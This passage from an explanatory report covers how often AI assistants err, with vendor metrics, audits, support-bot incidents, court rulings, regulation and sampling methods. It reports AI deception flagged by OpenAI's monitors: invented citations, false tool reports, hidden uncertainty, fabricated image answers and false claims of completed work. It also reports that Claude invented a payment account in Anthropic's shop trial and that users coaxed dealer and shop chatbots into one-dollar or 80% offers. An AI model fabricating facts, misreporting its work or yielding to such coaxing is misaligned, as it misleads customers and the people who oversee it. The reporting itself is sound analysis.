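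Error rates were higher in real conversations than on public test questions. According to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, gpt-5-thinking got at most about 1% of claims wrong on two public sets, which ask for biographies and for detailed answers about people, places and concepts. OpenAI used a different grading procedure for those sets, which may explain part of the gap.

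To check the grader, OpenAI had people judge the same claims independently. They agreed with the grader 75% of the time, and where they disagreed, OpenAI found that the grader tended to have caught a real error that the people missed. But the grader flags only 4.5% of claims, so it could hardly disagree with people about a quarter of them unless they flagged many more errors than it did. The people therefore probably checked a sample with an unusually high share of doubtful claims. If so, the 75% doesn't show how accurate the grader is on ordinary traffic.

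### From ordinary conversations to flagged ones

OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that 6.1% of the model's answers contained errors when it could search the web, compared with 12.0% when it couldn't. For GPT-5.1, search cut the share from 12.7% to 8.8%. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds that with browsing, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2's claims were wrong in each of five fields, including finance and law.

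These figures aren't directly comparable with those from August. Lyubimova's news report on the December results gives gpt-5-thinking an error rate of 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% in August. The claim rate fell by about three quarters while the response rate rose by about half, which suggests that OpenAI had changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counted claims. Comparing GPT-5.2's 0.8% of claims in December with gpt-5-thinking's 4.5% in August would therefore greatly overstate the progress. Within the December test, the claim rate was 1.1% for gpt-5-thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2.

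In 2026 OpenAI turned to harder prompts. The contents list of its March *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no section on hallucinations. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*, the company instead announced results on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI's August *GPT-5.6* (2026) used flagged conversations, fact-heavy conversations, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. The table gives the changes on flagged conversations.

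| Model | Compared with | Change on flagged conversations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false, responses 18% less likely to contain an error | Help Net Security |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct, responses with an error 3% less common | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims | OpenAI |
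| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rate about 60% lower | OpenAI |

The figures in the second row are consistent because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response than GPT-5.4. In a hypothetical example where errors occur independently, a model that makes eight claims per response and gets 4% of them wrong has an error in about 28% of its responses. If its successor makes ten claims per response and each is 23% less likely to be wrong, about 27% of responses still contain an error, so a customer who acts on the whole answer gains very little.

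OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports substantially fewer errors than for GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when the model has little time to reason. It warns that error rates on flagged conversations should be much higher than in normal use. OpenAI says it chose hard prompts partly to get a sensitive signal, but like hard benchmark questions, they don't show how often ordinary users receive a wrong answer.

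A test built from older models' failures can also overstate how much newer models have improved. If two models each get 5% of all questions wrong, but different questions, the second will do far better on a set made up of the first model's failures. OpenAI collects flags from several earlier models, so this effect may be small, but no one can separate it from real improvement using the published percentages.

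Other developers have published fewer comparable figures. Anthropic and Google have mainly published scores on fixed sets of questions, which don't estimate how often their models make errors in conversations with users.

### Fabrication, hidden doubts and unwanted replies

OpenAI also looks for replies that misrepresent what the model did or thought. Its monitors check both the model's reasoning and its answer for problems such as invented facts and citations, false reports of what a tool returned, and answers more confident than the reasoning behind them. In test traffic before release, OpenAI found such deception in 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1.

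That average hid an increase in one kind of failure. When OpenAI asked questions about images it had removed and required a strict answer format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 made up an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. With looser format requirements, GPT-5.2 did so 54% of the time. A shop could have the same problem if its software required the assistant to return only a number of days and the returns page failed to load. The software should allow "unknown" as a valid value.

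OpenAI now estimates rates of unintended outputs before a release by simulating the deployment. It takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and labels the results automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, a rate so low that a random sample of a few hundred conversations would almost certainly contain none. The simulation also predicted that the model would conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and falsely report completed work about 30% less often.

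OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the result with the model's real traffic. For these deceptive behaviours, the simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. That error is much larger than a predicted change of 10%, though some of it should cancel out because OpenAI compares two simulations. The sample excludes conversations with images, as well as users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. OpenAI also suspected that removing personal details from conversations had led its labelling system to report invented facts where there were none.

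Sycophancy has also fallen in real use. In early trials that gave some users gpt-5-main and others GPT-4o, OpenAI found that sycophancy was less common with gpt-5-main, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

### Outside tests of news, money and shopping answers

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published the largest outside test of assistants' news answers up to that point. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. They judged about 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact.

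The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing: 31% of answers had serious faults such as missing or misleading attributions. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. ChatGPT, for instance, named Francis as the current pope after his death. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of its sourcing.

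An answer could be true and still count as faulty because it credited the wrong broadcaster, so the 45% is not a hallucination rate. The 20% figure is more relevant to a shop. The error about the pope resembles the 45-day reply because both repeat something that used to be true.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims already circulating online. In August 2025 it asked ten chatbots about ten such claims, each in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. These results are consistent with the argument that a model that always answers will make more errors,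 but chatbots had also begun to search the web, where the false claims were circulating.

Each chatbot received only 30 prompts. Claude repeated a false claim in three of them, or 10%, but with so few prompts its true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 27%. The sample is large enough to distinguish Claude from the worst performer, which failed on 17 prompts, but not from chatbots with slightly higher rates.

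In November 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions on everyday subjects such as money, law, health and travel, and had experts rate the answers. Perplexity scored highest with 71%, ChatGPT got 64% and Meta AI came last with 55%. The scores combine accuracy with qualities such as clarity and usefulness, so a score of 64% doesn't mean that 36% of the answers were false.

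One question was about investing a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a tax-free British savings account, when the real allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led a customer to break the rules. Models had shown the same tendency to accept false premises in laboratory experiments. ChatGPT also wrongly told the testers that travel insurance was compulsory for visits to most EU countries.

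Tests of live shopping assistants are rarer. In 2025, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke of Cornell University asked Amazon's assistant Rufus the same product questions in several dialects of English. Its answers were worse for some dialects than for standard American English, and typing errors widened the gap. A question such as "this jacket machine washable?", without the "is", could get an irrelevant reply. A shop that tests its assistant only with carefully written questions would miss such failures.

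### New York City's chatbot and Anthropic's shop

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about the city's rules. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, tested it in March 2024. The chatbot told reporters that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in the city. When ten Markup staff members each asked about vouchers, all ten got the same wrong answer.

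The repeated questions make it unlikely that the chatbot's mistakes were due to chance. They can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the reporters chose questions on which mistakes would matter. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would end it, citing its cost and poor performance.

Anthropic ran a longer trial in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench. For about a month in 2025, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop that sold snacks and other items to staff. It chose the stock, set the prices, found suppliers and answered customers by chat, while people did the physical work.

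Claude lost money running a shop. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented, and it once promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. It let staff talk it into discounts and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When a customer pointed out that nearly everyone who received the staff discount was staff, it announced that it would end the discounts, but resumed them within days.

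Anthropic later repeated the trial with newer models, better tools and set procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop then mostly made a profit, although staff could still talk the model into unwise deals. Because all three were changed, it is unclear which change helped most. Many of the customers worked at an AI company and enjoyed looking for the model's weak points, so the trial is more useful for identifying what can go wrong in a shop than for estimating how often it happens.

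### Why outside tests find more errors

The 45% in the broadcasters' test is higher than the 4.8% in OpenAI's partly because the broadcasters also counted poor sourcing and missing context, while OpenAI's figure covers only major factual errors. The broadcasters' figure of 20% for major accuracy problems is a fairer comparison with OpenAI's.

Much of the remaining gap may come from the difference in models. The journalists collected the assistants' answers in May and June 2025, when ChatGPT's standard model was GPT-4o. OpenAI's test found a major error in 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses, which is close to the journalists' figure. The questions, graders and assistants differed, so the close match is partly luck. Still, it gives little reason to think that OpenAI was hiding a much higher error rate.

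The choice of questions matters more in the other tests. NewsGuard starts from claims it knows to be false, and consumer groups and reporters look for topics where a mistake would do harm. ChatGPT's users often ask for things that are easier to get right, so an auditor who tests only difficult subjects will report a much higher error rate than the assistant's overall rate. Both figures would be correct, but the auditor's is more relevant to a customer with a difficult question.

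Neither kind of measurement covers private companies' support assistants. OpenAI's figures concern ChatGPT, while a shop that builds on the same model adds its own instructions, help pages and tools. A grader that searches the web can't verify a statement such as "we sent your refund on Tuesday", because the evidence is in the shop's records. Outsiders can ask a shop's assistant about its returns policy, but they can't see other customers' conversations or check what the assistant did to those customers' orders. The companies have this information but rarely publish it.

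### How a company can measure its own assistant

A shop can measure its assistant's error rate with a random sample of real conversations. The sample must include conversations that nobody complained about, because a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain. It should also include conversations that ended in a transfer, since the assistant may have said something false before it. It is best to draw one reply from each conversation, because an early error often leads to others.

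For each reply, someone who knows the rules writes a reference answer without seeing the assistant's. The reference answer should be based on the policy in force on the day of the conversation, not on the pages the assistant retrieved. Otherwise the 45-day reply would pass, since it matches the outdated page. The reference answer should also list the facts the customer needed, such as the sale exception, so that raters notice omissions. If the reply reports an action, the raters check it against the log of tool calls.

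Two people then rate each reply separately. Suppose that of 300 replies, both accept 282, both reject six, and they disagree about twelve. They agree on 96% of all the replies, but on only six of the 18 that at least one of them rejected. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is about 0.48 here, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The shop should settle the twelve disputed cases and clarify its instructions to the raters before it trusts the result.

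The raters also record how serious each error is. A shop might use classes like these:

| Severity | Example | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The assistant calls a navy jacket black, and the customer notices | Counts it |
| Moderate | It gives the wrong opening hours | Corrects the cause |
| Serious | It promises a return that the shop will refuse | Contacts the customer |
| Critical | It gives false information about an allergen | Stops the assistant from answering such questions |

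If the raters find no errors at all, the true rate may still be above zero. With a true error rate r, the chance that n randomly chosen replies are all correct is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a shop checks 300 of its assistant's replies and finds no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1%. At 50,000 replies a month, that would mean about 500 wrong answers. The shop would need to check about 3,000 replies without finding an error to lower this limit to 0.1%. If it finds six errors in 300 replies, its best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

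A random sample can easily miss rare but critical errors. If one reply in a thousand contains dangerous advice, a sample of 300 replies has a 74% chance of including none. The shop can sample more heavily where errors would do the most harm, as long as it corrects for this when calculating the overall error rate. Suppose a tenth of its replies concern refunds. It checks 200 of these and finds 12 errors, then checks 200 of the rest and finds two. The error rates are 6% and 1%, so the overall rate is 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.5%. Dividing the 14 errors by 400 replies would give 3.5%, more than double the correct estimate.

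A grading model can read every conversation, but people still have to check the replies it passes as well as those it flags. Suppose it flags 400 of 10,000 replies, and people confirm that 240 of those are wrong. They also check 300 of the 9,600 replies it passed and find three errors, which suggests about 96 errors among all 9,600. The estimated total is 336 wrong replies, or 3.4%. The figure of 96 is very uncertain, because three errors in 300 are compatible with anything from about 20 to 280 among the 9,600. Checking more of the passed replies would improve the estimate most.

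Comparing two versions of an assistant takes larger samples than most companies would expect. A company needs about 2,300 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%. With only 300 from each, it could easily switch to a worse version.

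## Incidents, court rulings and consumer-protection rules

The public mostly hears about support assistants' failures from news reports and court cases. A single case can show how a false answer arose, what the customer did with it and what it cost the company.

### A login policy that did not exist

In April 2025, the AI coding tool Cursor began logging some users out when they switched devices. When a user asked customer support about it, an AI assistant called "Sam" replied that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy, Fortune reports. Cursor had no such policy. According to eWeek, the assistant's email described one device per subscription as "a core security feature".

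A bug actually caused the logouts. Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations*, a short news digest, attributes them to a race condition on slow connections, a fault that depends on which of two processes finishes first. Cursor's help pages probably didn't cover such a new bug, so the assistant generated a guess instead of declining to answer. The user had asked an ordinary question and couldn't easily check the answer, since a company can change its login policy at any time.

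Some users announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions. AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* describes the cancellations only as reported, and there is no public count of them. Michael Truell, a cofounder, corrected the false policy on Reddit and apologised. The company fixed the bug, announced refunds and began labelling AI-written support replies. With a label, the user would have known that Sam was not a person but could still have believed the made-up policy.

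### Outputs that users coaxed out

In three other well-known incidents, the user steered the chatbot towards the output. In January 2024, a customer of the parcel company DPD couldn't get its chatbot to find a missing parcel or give him a number to call. He started playing with it, and it swore at him and wrote a poem about how useless DPD was. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. The customer lost some time, and DPD was ridiculed around the world.

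A month earlier, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had prompted the dealer's chatbot to offer him a new Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar and to call the offer legally binding. The chatbot ran on a general-purpose OpenAI model and followed the visitor's instructions as readily as the dealer's. The dealer took the chatbot down and did not sell him the car.

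The British case from February 2026 rests on a single anonymous Reddit post by someone who described himself as the shop's owner. His chatbot was supposed to help visitors navigate the site and to take orders and contact details. According to dev.ua, a customer talked it into a 25% discount, then bargained until it offered 80%, on an order of more than £8,000. This took the customer about an hour, according to Hinojosa's article on the legal questions, *The Bot Gave Away the Store*. The chatbot also produced a coupon code, but the checkout rejected it, so the customer paid a deposit and typed the code into the order comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, and the customer threatened to sue.

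The chatbot could write a discount code but not activate it, which gave the owner time to notice. If it had had a discount tool, as in the jacket example, the shop might have shipped the goods at a fifth of their price. A software limit on the size of discounts would have worked however long the customer argued.

Hinojosa examines the promise under the doctrine of apparent authority, which depends on what the business led customers to believe its representative could do, rather than on what the representative was actually allowed to do. She argues that a shop that puts a chatbot in an official support role should normally keep the chatbot's promises, because customers can't see which ones the shop has authorised. But she considers this case more straightforward because of the customer's conduct. English contract law also counts against the customer. In a 1939 case, a seller of hare skins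 quoted a price per pound instead of per piece, and the court refused to enforce the offer because the buyer must have noticed the mistake. Someone who spends an hour pushing a discount up to 80% would struggle to claim he believed it was the shop's real price.

The same argument would not work against the Cursor user, who had no reason to doubt the answer. Invented facts and coaxed outputs also need different remedies. A shop can limit the damage from a coaxed discount by restricting what its assistant can do, but this does not help with an invented policy, which can cause harm if a customer simply believes it.

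### Why incidents can't be turned into rates

Nobody knows how many support conversations took place for each incident that reached the news, so news reports can't give an error rate. Ten reported false answers in a year could equally mean a thousand in total, if the press picks up one in a hundred, or ten million, if it picks up one in a million.

The press also favours strange cases. A swearing chatbot makes a better story than a customer who was told the wrong returns period, and people who coax out a funny reply usually want to share it. The OECD's incident monitor gathers its cases automatically from news sources, according to AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1039*, the Japanese version of the Cursor entry, so it has the same bias. Three of the four incidents above involve coaxing, but that proportion can't be applied to failures in general, because most customers never try it.

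The reported causes are uncertain too. Outsiders can't check DPD's explanation about a system update, and companies have an interest in describing a failure as a brief technical fault. Court cases are better documented because both sides must submit evidence, but only a small and unusual share of errors reaches court.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a customer-service chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the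 reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, which barred applications after travel.

Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023, after months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the linked page. The airline still refused to pay. Moffatt went to the tribunal without a lawyer.

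Moffatt didn't use the term, but the tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

| What the customer must prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| The company owed a duty of care | Yes, because it was selling a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | Yes, it contradicted the airline's own policy page |
| The company was negligent | Yes, it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
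| The customer reasonably relied on the statement | Yes, a customer can't know which part of a website is right |
| The reliance caused a loss | Yes, Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at full price |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and paraphrased it as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, wording that many reports attribute to the airline itself. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

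The airline's second defence was that the correct rule was one click away. The tribunal replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never submitted the text, so the tribunal disregarded them. Finally, the airline wanted to deduct a C$200 coupon that it had offered but Moffatt had not accepted.

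The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02. The damages are the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare, including taxes. The decision contains two C$10 addition errors in the airline's favour, so by the tribunal's own figures Moffatt should have received C$20 more.

Lawyers cite the case far more often than its rank would justify. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, as the law firm Lerners notes, and its decisions don't bind other courts. One member decided the case from written submissions, and Air Canada sent an employee who left out evidence the airline needed. In a message to colleagues titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal academic Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. For instance, the tribunal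 inferred carelessness from little more than the error itself, without explaining what reasonable care would have involved, such as how much testing.

It is also unclear whether Air Canada's chatbot was a language model, because the airline did not tell the tribunal how it worked. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the chatbot may have followed fixed rules and returned a prewritten answer that was wrong or out of date. If so, the error resembles the 45-day reply in the jacket example and is not a hallucination, although this is the most famous court case about chatbot hallucination. The reasoning would apply either way, because the tribunal held that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page.

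### The clinic whose chatbot invented qualifications

A higher court has since ruled on a chatbot that did hallucinate. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose two managing directors are known on social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025, someone asked the chatbot on Aesthetify's website whether the two men were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said yes. Asked for their exact title, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine, a title that does not exist in Germany. It ended each answer by offering an appointment. Both men are doctors, but neither has completed specialist training.

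The company's website had advertised some of its other doctors as specialists, but never the two directors. The model may have transferred the other doctors' titles to the directors, though the court did not investigate this. The company switched the chatbot off as soon as it received the complaint. It then added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for "specialist", and a filter that removes the word from replies. But it refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat the claims, and the association went to court.

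On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association under Germany's law against unfair competition. The company had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could tell why it had given these answers. The court accepted that no human had decided on each answer, but held that the company had chosen to use the chatbot and had enough control over it. The court's evidence for that control was the quick repair. A company that fixes its chatbot promptly therefore helps to prove that it could have fixed it earlier, although leaving the errors in place would surely have hurt its case more.

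The court held that the company was liable for its own conduct, so the court did not need to find carelessness. It added that the company would have lost even if carelessness had to be proved, because people considering cosmetic procedures will obviously ask about the doctors' qualifications, and the company should have tested that question before launch. Hiring an outside firm to build the chatbot did not remove the company's liability, because under this law a business is responsible for its contractors.

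Aesthetify also argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and will check its answers. The court knew of no evidence for this. It thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and added that the company was unlikely to have installed the chatbot if its customers distrusted it. The court left open whether a company is liable for a false answer that a user provokes with leading questions, so the ruling would not settle a case like the British discount.

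The company must pay €260 for the original warning letter, plus the costs of the case, and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not yet final in June. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision in the United States at that time.

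### Claims against the companies that build the models

Air Canada and Aesthetify used chatbots to talk about their own services. Courts have been more lenient in two cases where general-purpose assistants made false statements about other subjects.

In June 2025, a man in China asked an AI assistant about a university for a sibling's application. It gave the wrong location for a main campus. When he objected, it insisted it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong and suggested he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed, according to Sixth Tone.

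Cai sets out three findings in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, an October 2026 analysis for the privacy organisation IAPP. First, the promise did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and the company had not made the promise itself. Second, the assistant was a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault. Third, the company was not at fault, because it had warned users about the assistant's limits and taken measures against hallucination. The user had also not shown any actual harm. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, lists retrieval among the safeguards that have helped Chinese providers defend against such claims.

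The American case began in 2023, when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely told him that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of "defrauding and embezzling funds" from a gun-rights organisation, the ABA Journal reports. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled against him without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, explains that the court had three reasons, each sufficient on its own.

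The court first found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen repeated warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT could make things up, and had asked about a lawsuit filed after the model's training data ended. He did not believe the claim. The court also found that Walters had not proved fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025). As a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or probably false. Finally, the court found that Walters had suffered no damage, which he admitted under questioning, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

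This ruling offers a shop little reassurance, because Riehl was a sceptical professional who checked the answer, while a customer who asks a shop's own assistant about returns will probably believe it. Tedone also stresses that the decision depended on the details of Georgia's defamation law and American free-speech principles.

A regional court in Munich took a much stricter view of a general-purpose system when it ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above search results, on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). When users searched for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the summary described the publisher as known for dubious practices. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, a connection that none of the linked pages made.

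Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could check the links. The court ruled that the summary was Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. It said that an author can still be liable for a statement that readers could check elsewhere, and compared the summary to a newspaper headline that people read without opening the paper. It added that the feature would lose much of its benefit if users had to check every link. The court prohibited most of the disputed claims and did not need to decide whether Google was at fault. Google has announced an appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026).

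A Hamburg court held a chatbot operator liable for Grok's false public statement that a German association received government funding, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). The law firm SKW Schwarz concludes that when courts treat an AI output as the provider's own statement, the special protections for search engines and hosting services have limited application, if any.

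Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the Munich ruling could devastate AI Overviews if it stands. The essay cites tests that found errors in about 10% of the summaries and multiplies this by more than 5 trillion searches a year to get 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That figure is too high because Google does not show a summary for every search, and most errors harm nobody. But a company that can be sued for each harmful error has a reason to prevent rare ones, even if its average error rate is low. In Ontario, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

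### Why some claimants won and others lost

| Case | What the claimant wanted | Did the claimant need to prove fault? | Warnings or chances to check | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | Money | Yes, and succeeded | A link to the right policy was no defence | C$650.88 | Customer won |
| Hamm | An order to stop | No | General awareness that AI errs was no defence | Not required | Consumer group won, appeal allowed |
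| Munich | An order to stop | No | Links to sources were no defence | Not required | Publishers mostly won, Google is appealing |
| Hangzhou | Money | Yes, and failed | Warnings helped the provider | None shown | User lost |
| Walters | Money | Yes, and failed | Warnings helped OpenAI | None, as he admitted | Radio host lost |

The outcomes seem to depend more on what the chatbot was talking about than on whether the defendant was a developer or a deployer. The developers in the last three cases all offered their own systems to the public, so they were deployers as well. Air Canada knew its own fare rules and Aesthetify knew its directors' qualifications, so each could have checked the answers to obvious questions before launch. No provider can check in advance the answers to everything a general-purpose assistant might be asked. The Munich court still held Google liable, but it noted that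 Google could have compared the summary with the linked pages and had not done so even after the publishers complained.

The remedy sought also explains much of the difference in outcomes. Both claimants who asked a court to stop false statements succeeded without proving fault or loss. Of the three who sought damages, only Moffatt won, and he was the only one who could prove a loss. DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability, meaning liability without fault, for what chatbots tell consumers on a company's own website. The Canadian tribunal formally required negligence but inferred it from the error, so in practice its approach differed little from strict liability.

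None of these rulings decides whether a prominent warning would protect a shop. In Hamm, the company relied on what consumers supposedly know, not on a notice beside the chat window. The Munich court observed that the summary itself did not indicate that it might be unreliable. Warnings helped in Hangzhou and Georgia, but the users in those cases had caught the error. It would also be odd for a shop to invite customers to ask its assistant about returns and then argue that they should not have believed the answer.

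A customer who has to prove a loss may recover very little. The customer with the jacket bought it three weeks before she asked about returns, so the false "60 days" did not lead her to buy it. If the shop refuses to take the jacket back, she has probably lost only the postage, unless a court treats the answer as a binding promise. If she had bought the jacket because of the answer, she could claim much more. Few people would go to court in either case, which is one reason many countries let consumer associations or regulators act for them.

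### Rules in force and proposed

In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits misleading statements and omissions that are likely to change an average consumer's decision. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide, without going to court, that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The act applies to what a business tells consumers, whether a person or a machine wrote it, and the CMA has published guidance on AI and consumer law. A chatbot reply that leaves out an exception for sale items could count as a misleading omission, even if every sentence in it is true.

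The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly includes software, so an AI system can be a product. The Hangzhou court took the opposite approach. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

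The directive would not have helped Moffatt, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. If the jacket shop's assistant wrongly tells a customer that a lining contains no latex and she has a severe reaction, the directive does cover that kind of harm. It is less certain that she could show that the assistant was a defective product, because the directive excludes mere information. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Courts will have to decide whether a false answer from an assistant is more like that article or faulty software.

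The EU has no special rules on compensation for fault involving AI because the European Commission withdrew a proposal for them in 2025. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. This requirement would apply to an assistant that signs its emails "Sam". The Munich court noted that the only right the act gives people is to complain to a regulator, though they keep their rights under other laws.

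The United States relies mainly on state law and on regulators of particular industries. According to DLA Piper, a 2025 California law, AB 316, stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The same defence failed in Canada and Germany. Companies can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly to blame, so the law does not make them liable for every error.

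In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, warned about hallucinations, such as AI systems misinterpreting rules or giving inaccurate information about clients or markets. FINRA's existing rules on supervision and fair communication with customers apply whatever technology a firm uses, so a broker whose AI assistant misstates a fee can face disciplinary action even if no customer sues. New York City made a proposal on automated customer service in October 2026, after its own chatbot had given business owners illegal advice.

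### Insurance for chatbot errors

Companies can insure themselves against some of these costs. In 2025, Armilla began offering cover for legal claims and damages caused by an AI system that performs worse than expected. Insurers at Lloyd's of London back the policies. The insurer first assesses the system. If an assistant answered 95% of questions correctly at the start and later fell to 85%, the policy could pay for the resulting losses.

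Such a policy covers a decline in the assistant's performance, not ordinary errors. If the agreed level allows a 5% error rate, an assistant that gives 50,000 replies a month can get 2,500 of them wrong without triggering the policy. If one of those errors costs the shop £800, the shop must bear that loss itself. To make a claim, the shop must also prove that the error rate has risen, which requires regular sampling that few companies do.

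Other insurers have moved to exclude AI from their policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general liability policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. A fault in a widely shared model could cause small losses at thousands of companies at once, which an insurer would find harder to absorb than a large loss at one company. Deployers should therefore check the exclusions at each renewal rather than assume that their existing policy covers their chatbot.

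## Experiments and surveys on the people who read the answers

Most false answers do harm only if somebody acts on them. Jake Moffatt bought full-price tickets because of a chatbot's answer, whereas Frederick Riehl checked what ChatGPT told him about Mark Walters and didn't believe it. Researchers study this by giving people wrong answers and recording how many accept them. Such experiments can show what makes people more careful, but the participants have little to lose. Surveys cover real purchases but count only the errors that customers noticed.

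### How often people accept a wrong answer

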